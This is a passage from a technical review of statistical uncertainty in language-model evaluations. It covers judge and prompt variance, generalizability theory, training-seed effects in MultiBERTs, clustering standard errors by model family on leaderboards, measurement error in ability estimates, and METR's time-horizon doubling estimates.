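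Messing also used MMLU to compare ways of spending a fixed budget. A plan based on the decomposition used all 200 available questions before adding wordings. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that plan's. Asking each question once under a single wording stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, and at larger budgets the plan with more wordings had about half the error. That gain applies to accuracy on these 200 questions. Extra wordings would help much less for a claim about new questions, because most of the variance comes from tasks.

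The clearest demonstration of a shared error uses 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Messing scored the matches with three judges and five prompt wordings, then checked how often an interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. This coverage rate was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. More matches narrow the interval, but it stays centred on the result for one combination. If the scores are yes-or-no and the combinations' averages are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between combinations would explain the drop. Coverage would then fall to about 49% with 10,000 matches.

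Developers can exploit this noise by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best. Messing projects that a developer with 27 variants would gain 41 rating points if one judge with one wording does the scoring, 10 points with human votes, and 7 points with the average over all judges and wordings. These figures assume 3,464 votes per model, which is enough to remove most of the noise from votes but none of the noise from the choice of judge.

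For agents, the scaffold is a source of error in the same way as prompt wording. The published intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and the interaction between model and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models run under one scaffold, the interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points, so even with unlimited tasks the difference would need to be 9.7 points to be significant. A claim about how the models compare under that one named scaffold, rather than across scaffolds in general, doesn't need the interaction term.

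Like task difficulty, a judge's general strictness cancels from the difference between two models' scores. The interaction between tested model and judge remains, as when a judge prefers one model's style. Messing's decomposition leaves this interaction out, so the 43.8% in the safety data describes the uncertainty of a score and is of little use for judging a ranking. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) focuses on this interaction and shows that only adding judges can reduce it, however many tasks the benchmark has.

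### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced this problem with exams, and in 1963 Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory to address it. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard account. Tasks, raters and occasions are called "facets" in this theory. A G study estimates the variance from each facet and interaction, and a D study uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs, as Messing does with budgets.

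The theory also names an object of measurement, the thing the test is meant to tell apart. In an exam this is the student, and on a leaderboard it is the model. Variance between models is then signal, and the generalizability coefficient is its share of the total:

Eρ² = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(δ))

The coefficient Eρ², which suits rankings, uses the relative error variance σ²(δ). This variance includes everything that can change the gaps between models, such as interactions of models with tasks and prompts. For claims about the level of a score, the coefficient Φ instead uses the absolute error variance σ²(Δ), which also includes effects common to all models.

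Take the earlier variance components: 0.02 for models, 0.08 for tasks, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.10 for answers. Suppose that prompts add 0.001 and the interaction of models with prompts 0.004, and ignore any further interactions. With 500 tasks, V prompts and one answer per combination,

σ²(δ) = 0.004/V + 0.05/500 + 0.10/(500V)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + 0.08/500 + 0.001/V

With two prompts, σ²(δ) is 0.002 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0022, so Eρ² is 0.02/0.0222 = 0.90. With ten, σ²(δ) falls to 0.00052 and Eρ² rises to 0.97.

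| Prompts | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error of a difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.032 |

The last column is √(2σ²(δ)). Doubling the tasks to 1,000 with two prompts would raise Eρ² only from 0.901 to 0.905.

A reliability coefficient cannot replace a standard error, because it also depends on how much the models differ. If the variance between models were 0.005 instead of 0.02, Eρ² with two prompts would fall to 0.69, but the standard error of a difference would stay the same. The coefficient is also hard to estimate with few models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that the variance between n systems has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, even when the error variance is estimated from tens of thousands of scores.

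The reliability of essay scores can depend on whether the judges are human or AI. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), scores from two raters on two writing tasks had a reliability coefficient of 0.81 when the raters were human and 0.71 when they were AI. The ratio of error variance to true variance between writers was therefore about 1.7 times as high for the AI scores.

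Adding judges helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15% of the variance in the errors. The models agreed more with each other than with expert raters, and combining their ratings made them match student learning less well. Part of the shared error probably comes from the learning measure, which is noisy and identical for every model that rates a given lesson. Even so, a small variance between judges doesn't mean that the judges are right.

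### Which scores share a seed

"Seed" can mean several things in an evaluation. A sampling seed sets the random choices in one answer, while a training seed affects every answer the trained model gives. A seed in the evaluation software may determine the worked examples in a prompt, the numbers in a generated problem or the starting state of a simulated environment, and it then affects every model evaluated with it.

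| What the seed sets | Scores that share it | What to cluster on |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in one answer | That answer alone | Nothing beyond the task |
| Initial weights and order of training data | All answers from that trained model | Training run |
| One set of worked examples for the whole benchmark | All answers from all models | Set of examples |
| New worked examples for each task | All models' answers to that task | Task |
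| Details of a generated problem | All models' answers to that version | Version, or template if versions share one |
| Starting state of an environment | All models' attempts from that state | Starting state |

Each row applies only if the claim extends beyond the seeds used. A buyer who wants to know how well a released model works can treat its training run as fixed, but a researcher who claims that a training method works better needs several runs of that method. If the claim also covers new tasks, then both runs and tasks are sampled, and the standard error needs two-way clustering, by run and by task.

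Scores belong in the same cluster when they share a source of error. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore belong in one cluster, even if their fine-tuning seeds differ. Run 1 of one architecture and run 1 of another usually share only the label, so a matching seed number is not by itself a reason to cluster them.

Sampling seeds are normally not a shared source of error, but they become one if the software resets the random number generator to the same seed before every question and the model answers with a single token. The same random number then selects every answer, so an unlucky number can produce unlikely answers throughout the benchmark. Using a different seed for each answer avoids this.

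When two models receive the same worked examples or starting states, that choice affects the difference between their scores only through an interaction, such as when one set of examples helps one model more than the other. If only one set is used, adding tasks cannot separate the effect of that set from the effect of having examples at all.

### Twenty-five trainings of BERT

Thousands of papers built on Google's BERT, released in 2018, and most used the same few published versions. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model 25 times, with different initial weights and orders of training data, to find out how much results depended on those particular versions. They tested all 25 models on the same examples, so training seeds and examples were crossed.

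The Multi-Bootstrap resamples seeds and test examples the way the pigeonhole bootstrap resamples rows and columns, so it also overcounts the interaction. When the two methods being compared start from the same pretrained models, each round of resampling uses the same seeds for both. When their training runs are unrelated, each round draws seeds separately for each method but uses the same examples for both. The one-sided p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign.

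Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias as the correlation between how strongly a system linked gendered pronouns to each of 60 occupations and the share of women in that occupation. Across the 25 training seeds, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy on the same sentences was steady at 62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points. An evaluator with a single training run could therefore have found either a small bias or a large one.

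They then trained each model further on text in which they had randomly swapped the gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001. The next question was whether training on such text from the start would reduce the bias even more. It required 25 new training runs, so the comparison was unpaired:

| Resampled | Change in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
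| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The p-value of 0.005 is evidence that new training runs would again show less bias on these 60 occupations, but not that they would do so on other occupations. The relevant p-value for other occupations is 0.132, which may be somewhat too high because of the overcounted interaction.

Training seeds mattered most on examples unlike the training data. On a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, two fine-tuned models agreed on 93.6% of examples if they came from the same pretrained model and on 90.1% if they did not. On a subset of a harder test designed to defeat common shortcuts, agreement was 88.3% for models from the same pretrained model and 81.9% for the others. Accuracy on that subset ranged over nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds, so an evaluator can't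 assume that seed variance measured on an ordinary benchmark also holds for a stress test.

### How many seeds and prompts are enough

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) estimated reliability across both seeds and prompts. For seeds, Li and Ni trained an image classifier eight times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and scored the difficulty of each of the 50,000 training images. Reliability here is the share of the differences in difficulty between images that would reappear with a new seed. It was 0.58 for a score based on prediction errors early in training and 0.84 for one based on how much the model's confidence in the right label fluctuated.

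The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over K seeds, where ρ is the reliability with one:

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

To reach 0.9, the first score needs seven seeds and the second needs two. The formula also applies to prompts that an evaluator can treat as interchangeable. Li and Ni gave 15 small open models the same 2,365 science questions under 32 prompt configurations. With one configuration, the reliability of a question's difficulty was at most 0.65 for any model. When difficulty was averaged over all 32, its reliability was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. These figures describe the difficulty of individual questions, and a model's average score over thousands of questions can be much more stable.

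Half of the configurations contained no worked examples, and the other half contained the same two. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without the examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with them. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging the two settings produced a single winner in 15 of them. They therefore recommend averaging over a prompt feature only if its levels are interchangeable and the reported result isn't labeled with it. Wording and the order of answer options meet these conditions, but the number of worked examples does not, since papers report results as "two-shot" accuracy.

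All but one of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. On the science questions, its accuracy with the answer options in their original order rose from 67% to 89% when Li and Ni put the same two examples in earlier turns of a chat. The reversals on that benchmark thus partly reflect one way of formatting one pair of examples. The intervals around the gaps were valid for that setup, but they don't account for how the gaps might change with other examples or formats.

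The intervals also require every model to be tested on the same configurations. To measure the effect of breaking this requirement, Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using one half of its wordings and option orders against the other half, so any winner was false. Their method, which names a winner only if both settings agree, still named one in 3.6% of the splits, compared with 18.7% when the settings were averaged. When all models shared the same configurations, most rankings carried over to new wordings. The method had established which model was better in 93 comparisons on the science questions, and one of these results reversed on four wordings written afterwards.

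### Three seeds or one judge

With one judge, clustering by judge gives a standard error of zero, because the residuals in the only cluster sum to zero. The judge's leniency is part of the average, so no calculation on these scores can reveal it.

Three seeds give a poor estimate of the variance between seeds. If the seeds' average scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of that estimate is as large as the true variance. With two degrees of freedom, the critical value is 4.30, so a 95% interval extends 2.5 times the standard deviation estimated from the seeds on either side of their average. If an evaluator uses 1.96 instead, and seeds are the only source of error, the interval covers the true average 81% of the time.

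Messing's formula does slightly worse with three judges because it divides the sum of their squared deviations by three, whereas the usual sample variance divides by two. If differences between judges were the only source of error, its 95% intervals would cover the average for new judges 75% of the time. The good coverage on Chatbot Arena was for the average of the three judges used, which is easier to cover.

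With only three seeds, bootstrapping underestimates the variance between seeds by a third on average, and one resample in nine contains the same seed three times. Sellam and colleagues used five pairs of runs to test whether doubling BERT's training time improved its accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another. They reported a gain of 0.7 points with p < 0.001. A one-sided sign test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031, so their p-value relies heavily on a variance estimated from only five pairs.

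An evaluator with so few seeds or judges can name them, treat them as fixed and limit the claim to them. Publishing the result for each seed shows readers the spread, although a fourth seed will fall outside the range of the first three half the time. Messing recommends repeating the analysis with each judge left out in turn. In the safety data, the judges' share of the variance then ranged from 68% to 83%, so the finding did not depend on any single judge. Finding out which judge is right still requires human labels on some of the tasks.

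If a baseline has only one training run, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the method with many runs and reporting where the baseline falls relative to it. This can show that the method usually beats that one model, but not that it beats the baseline's training method, because the baseline's variance across training runs is unknown.

An evaluator can also calculate how much missing variance would change the conclusion. Suppose one run of a new training method beats one run of the old method by 5 points, with a paired standard error of 1.67 points for new tasks. For the difference to stay significant, the total standard error must be below 5/1.96 = 2.55 points. That leaves √(2.55² − 1.67²) = 1.93 points for the two training runs together, or 1.4 points for each. If accuracy varies by more than 1.4 points between runs of the same method, the result doesn't show that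 the new method is better. The 25 BERT models varied by 1.2 points on the pronoun test, and with that much variation a 5-point difference would only just be significant.

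## Explaining scores across thousands of related models

Researchers who want to know why some models score higher than others need data on many models, which public leaderboards provide. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, tested open models on six benchmarks with the same software. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 submissions made by March 2025, with about 88 million answers to 20,743 questions. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), mathematics (MATH Level 5), following instructions (IFEval) and two kinds of reasoning (BBH and MuSR). A regression of these scores on model size would give a tiny conventional standard error, which would greatly understate the uncertainty because many submissions are variants of the same few base models.

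### Variants of the same base model

A fine-tune is a base model that has been trained further. A merge combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of one base model, and a quantized copy stores the same weights with fewer digits. All three inherit most of the base model's strengths and weaknesses. If a base model is unusually good for its size, a hundred variants of it will be too, and a regression that treats them as independent counts one lucky training run a hundred times. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication.

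They used generalizability theory to measure where the similarities come from. Each observation was one submission's score on one benchmark. They grouped the observations in four crossed ways, by 119 architectures (a base architecture and its generation), six benchmarks, 878 contributors (roughly, the accounts that submitted the models) and 61 deployment types (such as chat tuning, merging or reduced numerical precision).

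| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Other interactions | 12.5% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

Contributors account for about 9% of the variance, more than architecture and deployment type combined. Their share rises to about 15% after excluding variance from benchmark difficulty, which is the same for every submission and can't change a ranking. The contributors' share may reflect training data, computing budgets or tuning methods, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading it as a causal effect. Contributors also had a larger share than architectures under finer and coarser groupings, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architectures.

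The same components imply how strongly two submissions' averages over the six benchmarks are correlated:

| What the two submissions share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Architecture only | 0.14 |
| Contributor only | 0.29 |
| Architecture and contributor | 0.55 |
| Architecture, contributor and deployment type | 0.92 |

If submissions have a correlation of ρ, n of them count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten variants that share all three traits therefore count as 1.08 independent submissions.

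*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares related models directly and reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, about 0.71 within families of community merges and fine-tunes, 0.78 between successive versions of a model, and 0.90 between checkpoints of one training run. Analysts should not use these figures directly in Moulton's formula, because they come from different populations and probably include the effect of question difficulty, which unrelated models also share.

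### Base-model families as clusters

The usual remedy is to cluster standard errors by base-model family. Suppose the regressor is a trait that all submissions of one architecture share, such as whether the developer published the training data. If 4,281 submissions were spread evenly over 119 architectures, each would have about 36, and Moulton's factor would be 1 + 0.14 × 35 = 5.9. The conventional standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.4.

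Clustering by family misses some correlation because a contributor may apply the same training recipe to base models from several families. The correlation of 0.29 suggests that sharing a recipe matters. Families and contributors are crossed, so an analyst can use two-way clustering by both. Neither grouping captures the correlation that arises when a model is trained on the outputs of another family's model.

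Grouping models by family leaves far fewer clusters. The coarsest grouping that Hardy and colleagues tried has 54 families, and popular base models have far more variants than others. Suppose four families each contribute 20% of the submissions and the other 50 share the rest. The effective number of clusters, commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is then 6.2. A data set with thousands of rows would have the same statistical problems as one with about six models, and critical values based on 54 clusters would be too small. Narrower families, such as one for each size of a base model, give more clusters, but the analyst then has to assume that models of different sizes are independent even when one team trained them on the same data.

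Comparisons within model families lose less precision. To find out whether chat tuning helps, an analyst can subtract each base model's score from its fine-tune's score. This cancels out the base model's ability, just as a paired difference between two models cancels out task difficulty. The standard errors still need to be clustered by family if tuning helps some families more than others.

### Size, length and their product

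The right clusters also depend on what the regressor describes. Suppose 20 unrelated models answer the same 500 tasks, and an evaluator regresses the scores on model size x, task length l and their product. The product shows whether larger models cope better with long tasks. Both x and l have mean 0 and variance 1. The errors then contain four systematic parts:

M(m) + T(t) + b(t)·x(m) + c(m)·l(t)

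M and T are the model and task effects that size and length don't explain. The slope b(t) is the extra effect of size on task t, and c(m) is the extra effect of length on model m. In a complete table, the errors of the three estimated coefficients are approximately

size: average of x(m)·M(m) over models + average of b(t) over tasks

length: average of l(t)·T(t) over tasks + average of c(m) over models

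product: average of x(m)·c(m) over models + average of l(t)·b(t) over tasks

As in the earlier regression on training compute, T(t) and the difficulty of a whole benchmark cancel from the size coefficient, because x sums to zero across the models on every task. The term b(t)·x(m) does not cancel, because the regression multiplies it by x(m) again, and x² is never negative. If size matters more on the chosen tasks than on tasks in general, the estimated size effect is too large, no matter how many models are included.

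To see how much each part matters, take the earlier variance components and five answers per cell. Let b account for 0.005 and c for 0.002 of the interaction variance of 0.05. The approximate standard errors are:

| Regressor | Clustered by model only | Clustered by task only | Correct for new models and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.0317 | 0.0040 | 0.0319 |
| Length | 0.0103 | 0.0129 | 0.0163 |
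| Size × length | 0.0103 | 0.0040 | 0.0108 |

For the size coefficient, clustering by model is nearly enough, because the average of b over 500 tasks is close to zero. The length coefficient here requires clustering by both model and task. If length had the same effect on every model's score, c would be zero and clustering by task would be enough. The coefficient on the product also requires both in principle, but most of its variance comes from the models, because there are only 20 of them.

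Clustering by model is no longer enough for the coefficient on size if the 500 tasks come from six benchmarks and the slopes differ between benchmarks rather than between tasks. The slopes then add 0.005/6 = 0.00083 to the variance instead of 0.005/500 = 0.00001, which raises the standard error from 0.032 to 0.043. Claims about new benchmarks therefore require clustering by benchmark as well as by model, although six clusters are too few for that to work well. Clustering by benchmark is unnecessary if the claim is only about these six.

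### Two reliabilities for the effect of size

On the leaderboard, the slopes do differ. Hardy and colleagues let the effect of size vary with benchmark, architecture, contributor, deployment type and their combinations. They measured size as the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, so the slope is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. Their estimates imply an average slope of about 10.9 points, with a standard deviation of 10.3 between contexts. They define the reliability of the slope as

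(average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of slopes between contexts)

which is 10.9²/(10.9² + 10.3²) = 0.53. If the slopes were normally distributed, size would have a negative effect in about one context in seven.

This reliability measures how much the effect of size varies, whereas a standard error measures how precisely we know its average. Differences between benchmarks contribute 32 of the total slope variance of 106. For a claim about new benchmarks, these differences alone give the average slope across the six benchmarks a standard error of √(32/6) = 2.3 points. With a critical value of 2.57, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points, so the average effect is clearly positive. More benchmarks would narrow that interval but would not raise the reliability, because the slopes would vary as much as before.

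In an appendix, Hardy and colleagues define a second reliability, easily confused with the first, that uses the squared standard error in place of the variance of slopes. With a standard error of 2.3, this second reliability would be 0.96. A reader who mistook the first reliability, 0.53, for the second would conclude that the slope was only 1.06 standard errors from zero.

The value of 0.53 also depends on assuming that a context's slope is unrelated to its intercept, the expected score at one billion parameters. When Hardy and colleagues dropped this assumption, the slope variance between contributors rose from 18 to 39, although the fit was unstable. The meaning of the assumption also depends on the model size chosen for the intercept, so making it at one million parameters would specify a different regression.

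The reliability of 0.97 is for a different slope. Hardy and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the question's difficulty, a general ability and an ability specific to the benchmark. They then regressed the abilities on size, tuning type and contributor, and repeated the analysis on 500 random subsets of the questions. The slope for general ability was 1.05, and a reliability of 0.97 means that the standard deviation around it was only about 0.18.

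That variation is mostly between subsets of questions. The paper describes the index as a measure of stability across contributors, but the formula in its appendix uses the variance between subsets. The published code also gives contributors different intercepts but the same slope. The 0.97 therefore shows that the slope hardly depends on which questions are used. It is weak evidence about new model families, because every subset uses the same submissions and any luck in training their base models affects all 500 results. The regression also has no term for architecture, so it does not account for similarities between different contributors' fine-tunes of the same base model.

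Separating general from specific ability also removes some of the variation by design. The MMLU-Pro ability has an additional size slope of 0.52, while the other five specific slopes lie between −0.08 and 0.13. Leaving out all the slope variance that involves benchmarks raises the first reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70. The rest of the gap reflects other differences between the two measures, which Hardy and colleagues note are not directly interchangeable.

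When models were ranked by estimated general ability, the rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Part of the difference may arise because the leaderboard average reflects benchmark-specific abilities as well as general ability.

### Correlated residuals among questions

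The ability model assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent given its abilities. Hardy and colleagues tested this by calculating how much the fit would improve if two questions' residuals were allowed to correlate. They compared six structures, from a single ability to general and specific abilities that could be correlated, and found correlated residuals in all of them. Benchmark labels explained only part of the pattern. When they randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, a standard measure of misfit for the preferred structure rose only from 0.049 to 0.058.

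A model's residuals on different questions may be correlated because of a habit that affects many questions, such as ignoring the required answer format. If the habit z has variance σ²(z) across models and affects questions i and j with strengths h(i) and h(j), it adds h(i)·h(j)·σ²(z) to the covariance of their residuals. Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of the 686 mathematics questions would make the variance of a model's average residual 1 + 0.01 × 685 ≈ 7.9 times as large as under independence.

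When a claim is about a population of models, clustering by model accounts for this correlation, unlike clustering by question. When a claim is about one named model, the habit is a fixed part of that model's performance, so it lowers the expected score but does not make randomly drawn questions dependent.

### Incomplete tables and estimated abilities

The Open LLM Leaderboard is about 99% complete, so benchmark difficulty cancels from the size slope almost exactly. In a sparse table, difficulty may distort the slope. Suppose every model would score 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one. If small models attempted only the easy benchmark and large models only the hard one, large models would appear to be 40 points worse. Including a constant for each benchmark solves this problem if enough models of different sizes attempted each benchmark. It does not help if developers publish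 scores only on benchmarks that suit their models.

Many analysts instead combine the available scores into one estimated ability per model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, did this for 782 models and 64 benchmarks, although scores existed for only 3,796 of the 50,048 possible pairs. Zhu then used estimated ability as a regressor to estimate how fast the price of AI services had fallen at a given ability. The standard errors of the ability estimates ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135.

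Random errors in an outcome make a slope less precise, but errors in a regressor also bias it. In the textbook case, where the error is unrelated to everything else, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by

τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of true ability and s is the standard error of the estimates. One of Zhu's estimates of τ² is 0.275. The factor would be 0.94 if every ability had the median standard error, and 0.02 if every ability had the largest.

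Zhu compared three ways of treating the error for January 2025 to July 2026. The gradient is the increase in log price for a one-standard-deviation increase in ability.

| Treatment of ability | Median price gradient | Annual fall in log price |
|---|---|---|
| Use the estimates as if they were exact | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Shrink imprecise estimates towards the average of their cohort | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Draw random values from each model's plausible range | 0.56 | 0.51 |

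None of the three treatments is clearly right. The random draws make the gradient too small because Zhu generated them without using prices, so they add noise unrelated to price. The shrinkage method, regression calibration, normally makes the gradient steeper by undoing the bias from measurement error, but here it made the gradient flatter, probably because precision varies so much between models.

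The intervals may also be too narrow. Zhu clustered by listing, meaning one model sold by one provider, and there were 701 listings for 500 models. An error in a model's estimated ability affects all of its listings, so clustering by model would be safer, and clustering by family would be safer still. The interval for the calibrated rate, 0.43 to 1.07, also treats the adjusted abilities as known. To include the uncertainty in those abilities, an analyst could resample families, estimate the abilities again and rerun the price regression each time.

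Resampling models would still not account for errors in the ability scale itself. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks whose results suggested that test questions had leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the calibrated rate fell from 0.75 to 0.35. The exclusion changed the distances between models' abilities, and the price regression depends on those distances.

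Another option is to use only configurations with every score, as Zhu did in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which tests whether benchmarks of paid work measure a distinct ability. Of 548 configurations on a leaderboard, 421 had enough scores to include, but only 96 had all twelve. Zhu did not fill in missing scores and limited the claims to those 96. Predicting the work benchmarks from the others with three estimated abilities instead of one general ability lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

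Some of these configurations are the same base model at different reasoning settings. In each round of cross-validation, Zhu re-estimated the abilities without the test configurations, so their scores did not affect the fitted abilities. But the test is still too easy if one setting of a base model is in the training set and another is in the test set, so all settings of a base model should stay in the same fold. The dependence between settings could also make the interval too narrow. The interval would reach zero if the true variance were 4.2 times the reported variance. If every base model had the same number of settings, this dependence alone could increase the variance that much only with more than four settings per base model.

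### When a leaderboard contains every public model

If a leaderboard contained every public model, its model families would no longer be a sample of the public ones. Abadie and colleagues published the final version of their paper on when to cluster in 2023, and it covers this situation. The two reasons for clustering are still sampled clusters and clustered assignment. If the data contain a share q of all clusters in a finite population, the variance of the estimated average treatment effect is

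V(q) = q·V(1) + (1 − q)·V(cluster)

V(cluster) is the usual clustered variance, and V(1) is the correct variance when no cluster is missing. The difference between them grows with the number of observations per cluster and with how much the treatment effect varies between clusters.

Clustering can change a standard error a lot. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of attending college on log earnings from census data on 2.6 million people in all 50 US states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with clustering by state, and 0.0035 with a correction for having data from every state. In simulations based on these data, the true standard error was 5.9 on a normalized scale. Without clustering, the estimated standard error averaged 1.9, and 95% intervals covered the true effect only 47% of the time. With clustering, it averaged 44.9,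 and the intervals always covered the true effect.

With the simulation's values, sampling 90% of the clusters instead of all of them raises the standard error from 5.9 to √(0.9 × 5.9² + 0.1 × 44.9²) = 15.3. The share of clusters sampled, q, cannot be estimated from the data, so the analyst has to know which population the claim is about. If the claim describes existing public models, a complete leaderboard has q = 1, and sampling gives no reason to cluster by family. If the claim is about future families, the leaderboard is at best a small sample from a hypothetical population, and the usual clustered standard error is appropriate. The Open LLM Leaderboard was incomplete in any case, and Hardy and colleagues note that its submissions do not represent all language models.

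Assignment can still require clustering when q = 1. A developer chooses a base model's size before training, and its fine-tunes normally inherit that size. Because size is assigned to whole clusters, standard errors for its effect need to be clustered by base model, or by family if the developer planned several sizes together. The correction that Abadie and colleagues used on the census data doesn't work for size, because it requires the variable to differ within clusters. It could work for chat tuning, which some variants of a base model have and others don't. If an evaluator randomly assigned one of two prompts to each submission on a complete leaderboard, neither sampling nor assignment would require clustering by family.

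The assignment argument applies imperfectly to model size, because developers do not choose sizes at random. Larger models may also have better training data or more experienced developers. Clustering accounts for the shared assignment but does not remove confounding from these differences.

Even a leaderboard with every public model contains only some of the possible benchmarks, so the benchmarks are a separate source of sampling error. In a simulation from the 2017 version of the paper by Abadie and colleagues, a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of 100 clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. The within-cluster correlations of the residuals and of the treatment were both only 0.001, yet the standard error was 0.004 without clustering and 0.100 with it. The larger figure equals the standard deviation of the effects, 1, divided by √100. Abadie and colleagues prefer the smaller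 one because their 100 clusters are the whole population. If the clusters are benchmarks and the treatment is a larger model size, the larger figure is the right one for a claim about new benchmarks.

*Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) extends these arguments to crossed indexes. It justifies two-way clustering when assignment is clustered along one index and sampling along the other. Estimating the effect of model size from a complete leaderboard fits this description if size is assigned by base model and the benchmarks are treated as a sample from a wider population. If the claim covers only the leaderboard's own benchmarks, also clustering by benchmark can inflate the standard error. In one simulation in *Design-Based Multi-Way Clustering* (2023), clustering on an unnecessary index quadrupled the variance, which doubles the standard error.

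## Capability trends over time from a shared task set

Shared tasks also matter when the regressor is a model's release date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

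Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the horizon of any one model. A month of human work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. Growth of that size takes nine or ten months at the November pace and 18 months at the older pace.

### From task scores to a doubling time

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take humans between a second and 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length t. Each model attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve to each model separately:

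P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps large families from dominating. For a typical model, the task length with an 80% success rate was about a fifth of h, which implies a β of 0.86. A model with a horizon of 110 minutes, the estimate for OpenAI's o3, would then complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

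Release dates enter only in the next step, a regression across models:

log₂(h) = a + b · (release date)

The doubling time is 1/b, which the regression estimated at 207 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3's horizon was 3,300 times as long, or 11.7 doublings.

### What METR's intervals resample

The 95% interval for that doubling time was 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 bootstrap rounds that drew task families with replacement, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks. They kept the models fixed, so the interval describes how the trend for these models might look on similar tasks. They did resample models in a separate analysis of when horizons would reach one month. The bootstrap for the doubling time also takes the human times, the form of the success curve and each model's scaffold as given.

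Resampling whole tasks is essential here because repeated runs of the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent given the task's length, the share would have been about 60%.

METR (2026) revised the task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. These are the estimates on both suites, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

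| Estimate | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023), minutes | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Horizon of GPT-5, minutes | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, minutes | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2023, days | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024, days | 109 | 89 |

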